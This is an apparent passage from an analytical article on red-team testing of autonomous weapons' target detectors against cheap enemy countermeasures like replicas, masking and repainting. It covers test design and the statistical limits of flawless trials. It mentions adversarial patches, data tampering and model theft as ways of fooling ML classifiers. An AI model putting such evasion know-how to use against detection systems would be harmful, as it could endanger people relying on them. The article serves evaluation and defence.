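SABER's programme page lists no results. Proposals were due on 6 May 2025, so the 24-month programme should run until at least May 2027. Any results that expose weaknesses in weapons about to enter service may stay secret.

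It is also unclear how much attention the red teams will give to simple measures. The attacks DARPA lists as background are tampering with training data, stealing models and designing patches that mislead a classifier, all of which come from the research literature. The Marines with the cardboard box didn't need these techniques, and most of the countermeasures seen in Ukraine don't either. A red team of machine-learning specialists could spend months designing a patch and never test a tarpaulin, so adding a few soldiers to the team would help.

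### Choosing the countermeasures

A test against an adaptive enemy should start with a written list of what the enemy has the means to do. For a supply road, the list might include nets, any paint, plywood replicas that cost less than a truck, and jamming for ten minutes at a time. This is the set A from which the enemy picks the worst case. The testers should also record what they left out, so that a commander who sees it knows the result doesn't cover it.

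The red team should be able to study the detector, because secrecy preserved little accuracy in RAND's experiment. Ideally, a second team would learn only whether the weapon attacked. If the first team gets 60% of its replicas past the detector and the second gets 15%, much of the protection depends on the enemy never capturing a drone and studying its detector.

A success by either team needs repeating before anyone treats it as a miss rate. Suppose a team tries 20 designs once each, and the detector misses each design 10% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is

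1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

The successful design may have worked only by luck. The testers should therefore let the team search freely, then run fresh trials on its best designs and report only the results of those trials.

The developers also have to keep whole families of countermeasures out of the training data. If they train on ten paint schemes and test on an eleventh, they learn how the system handles new paint but very little about how it would handle its first replica. Malware researchers have a similar problem when a random split puts variants of the same family in both training and test sets.

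One way to do this with five families is to train five versions of the system, each without one family, and test each version on the family it hasn't seen. The worst of the five results is the most informative. However, the army will want to field a version trained on all five, which leaves no unseen family to test it on. The five results therefore measure how well the training method prepares a system for an unseen family, but the finished weapon itself hasn't been tested on one. An independent tester could keep a sixth family secret for a final trial, but only once, because the developers will want to train on it afterwards.

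### Counting different errors separately

Replicas, masking and repainting cause different errors, so a single score would hide them.

| What the testers put out | Error to count | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | The weapon attacks | All replicas |
| Masked people and vehicles | The system marks no object | All masked people and vehicles |
| Repainted army vehicles | The weapon ignores the vehicle or halts | All repainted army vehicles |
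| Civilian vehicles | The weapon attacks | All civilian vehicles |
| Ordinary army vehicles | The weapon ignores the vehicle or halts | All ordinary army vehicles |

The ordinary vehicles provide the comparison missing from accounts of the Marines' trial. The last column matters most for masking because it also includes people the system never marked. Testers should run each group with and without a working link to the operator, since a halt is a much bigger problem when nobody can answer.

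### Thirty trials without a miss

Suppose an army shows its weapon 30 replicas and the OOD detector flags every one. If the detector's true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 trials, this gives 9.5%. So a perfect score in 30 trials still allows the detector to miss about one replica in ten.

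| Independent trials, no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in the 30 trials would raise the limit to about 15%. The testers would need 46 trials with no more than one miss to bring it back to 10%.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. Suppose the army owns three replicas and flies past each one ten times. If the detector reacts to a given replica the same way every time, the 30 flights provide no more information than three, and three successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%. Building more replicas would probably help more than flying at different heights and times of day, though both help.

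Testers also need separate trials for each family, because thirty flawless trials with paint don't narrow the range for the replica error rate. To be 95% confident that the error rates for replicas, masking and repainting are all below 10%, they need 39 flawless trials of each, or 117 in total.

Even this applies only to countermeasures like those in the test. If all 30 replicas were inflatable, the next ones could be plywood, and the detector might miss them all.

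Drawing designs at random from the list of affordable ones doesn't solve this either. If the list has 1,000 designs and the detector catches all 30 that the testers drew, around 90 of the others could still get past it every time. The trials limit the average miss rate over the list, while evidence about the worst case comes from the red team's search.

### An expiry date on the result

Test results should have an expiry date, because estimates of how long a measure or weapon stays effective in Ukraine range from two weeks to about seven months. They should expire sooner if the enemy introduces something that wasn't on the list. The directive's rule about new countermeasures has a similar purpose, but it applies only to modified weapons that need senior approval, even though unmodified weapons can also become outdated.

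The expiry date restricts how certain testers can be. At five trials a day, 30 trials each of replicas, masking and repainting would take 18 days, almost a third of an eight-week cycle. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take 897 trials in all, or about six months. By then the enemy would probably have changed its measures several times.

Simulation could provide far more trials, and the Department of Defense wants testers to use it whenever feasible to check later changes to a weapon's software. But simulated paint and mud are the kind of controlled conditions that SABER is trying to get away from. A sensible compromise would be to use software to search thousands of simulated designs, then have testers build the most successful ones for the field trials.

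### Measures that nobody foresees

One objection to red-team testing is that no red team can foresee everything an enemy will try. The enemy has more people, more time and a much stronger reason to succeed. Commanders could also become overconfident in a weapon that passes, which may be worse than having no test.

The objection is correct about rare weaknesses but much less so about common ones. If a share f of the affordable measures beats the system, and a red team tries k of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

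1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With 22 attempts, the team has a 90% chance of finding a weakness that 10% of measures exploit. If only 1% of measures exploit it, the chance is 20%. An army whose units make 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of finding it, if they can tell which attempts worked.

A red team therefore can't show that a weapon is safe from its enemy, but it can find failures that are easy to cause and that an enemy would otherwise find in the first week. Fixing those failures forces the enemy to search longer or spend more. The Marines' countermeasures cost almost nothing, and a day of testing exposed them before anyone's life depended on the sensor.

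Combat will eventually reveal some of what the red team missed, and the Pentagon seems willing to rely partly on that. Under a new initiative called Project Agincourt, it will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which autonomous systems to expand and which to cut, according to an October 2026 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

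Combat tests a weapon against the real enemy, so nobody has to guess which countermeasures that enemy can afford. But it provides poor data on the errors those countermeasures cause. A camouflaged soldier whom the weapon never detected doesn't appear in its records, and the crew may count a destroyed decoy as a success. To learn from combat, the army would have to keep the footage from every flight, including those that ended without an attack, and pay someone to review it.
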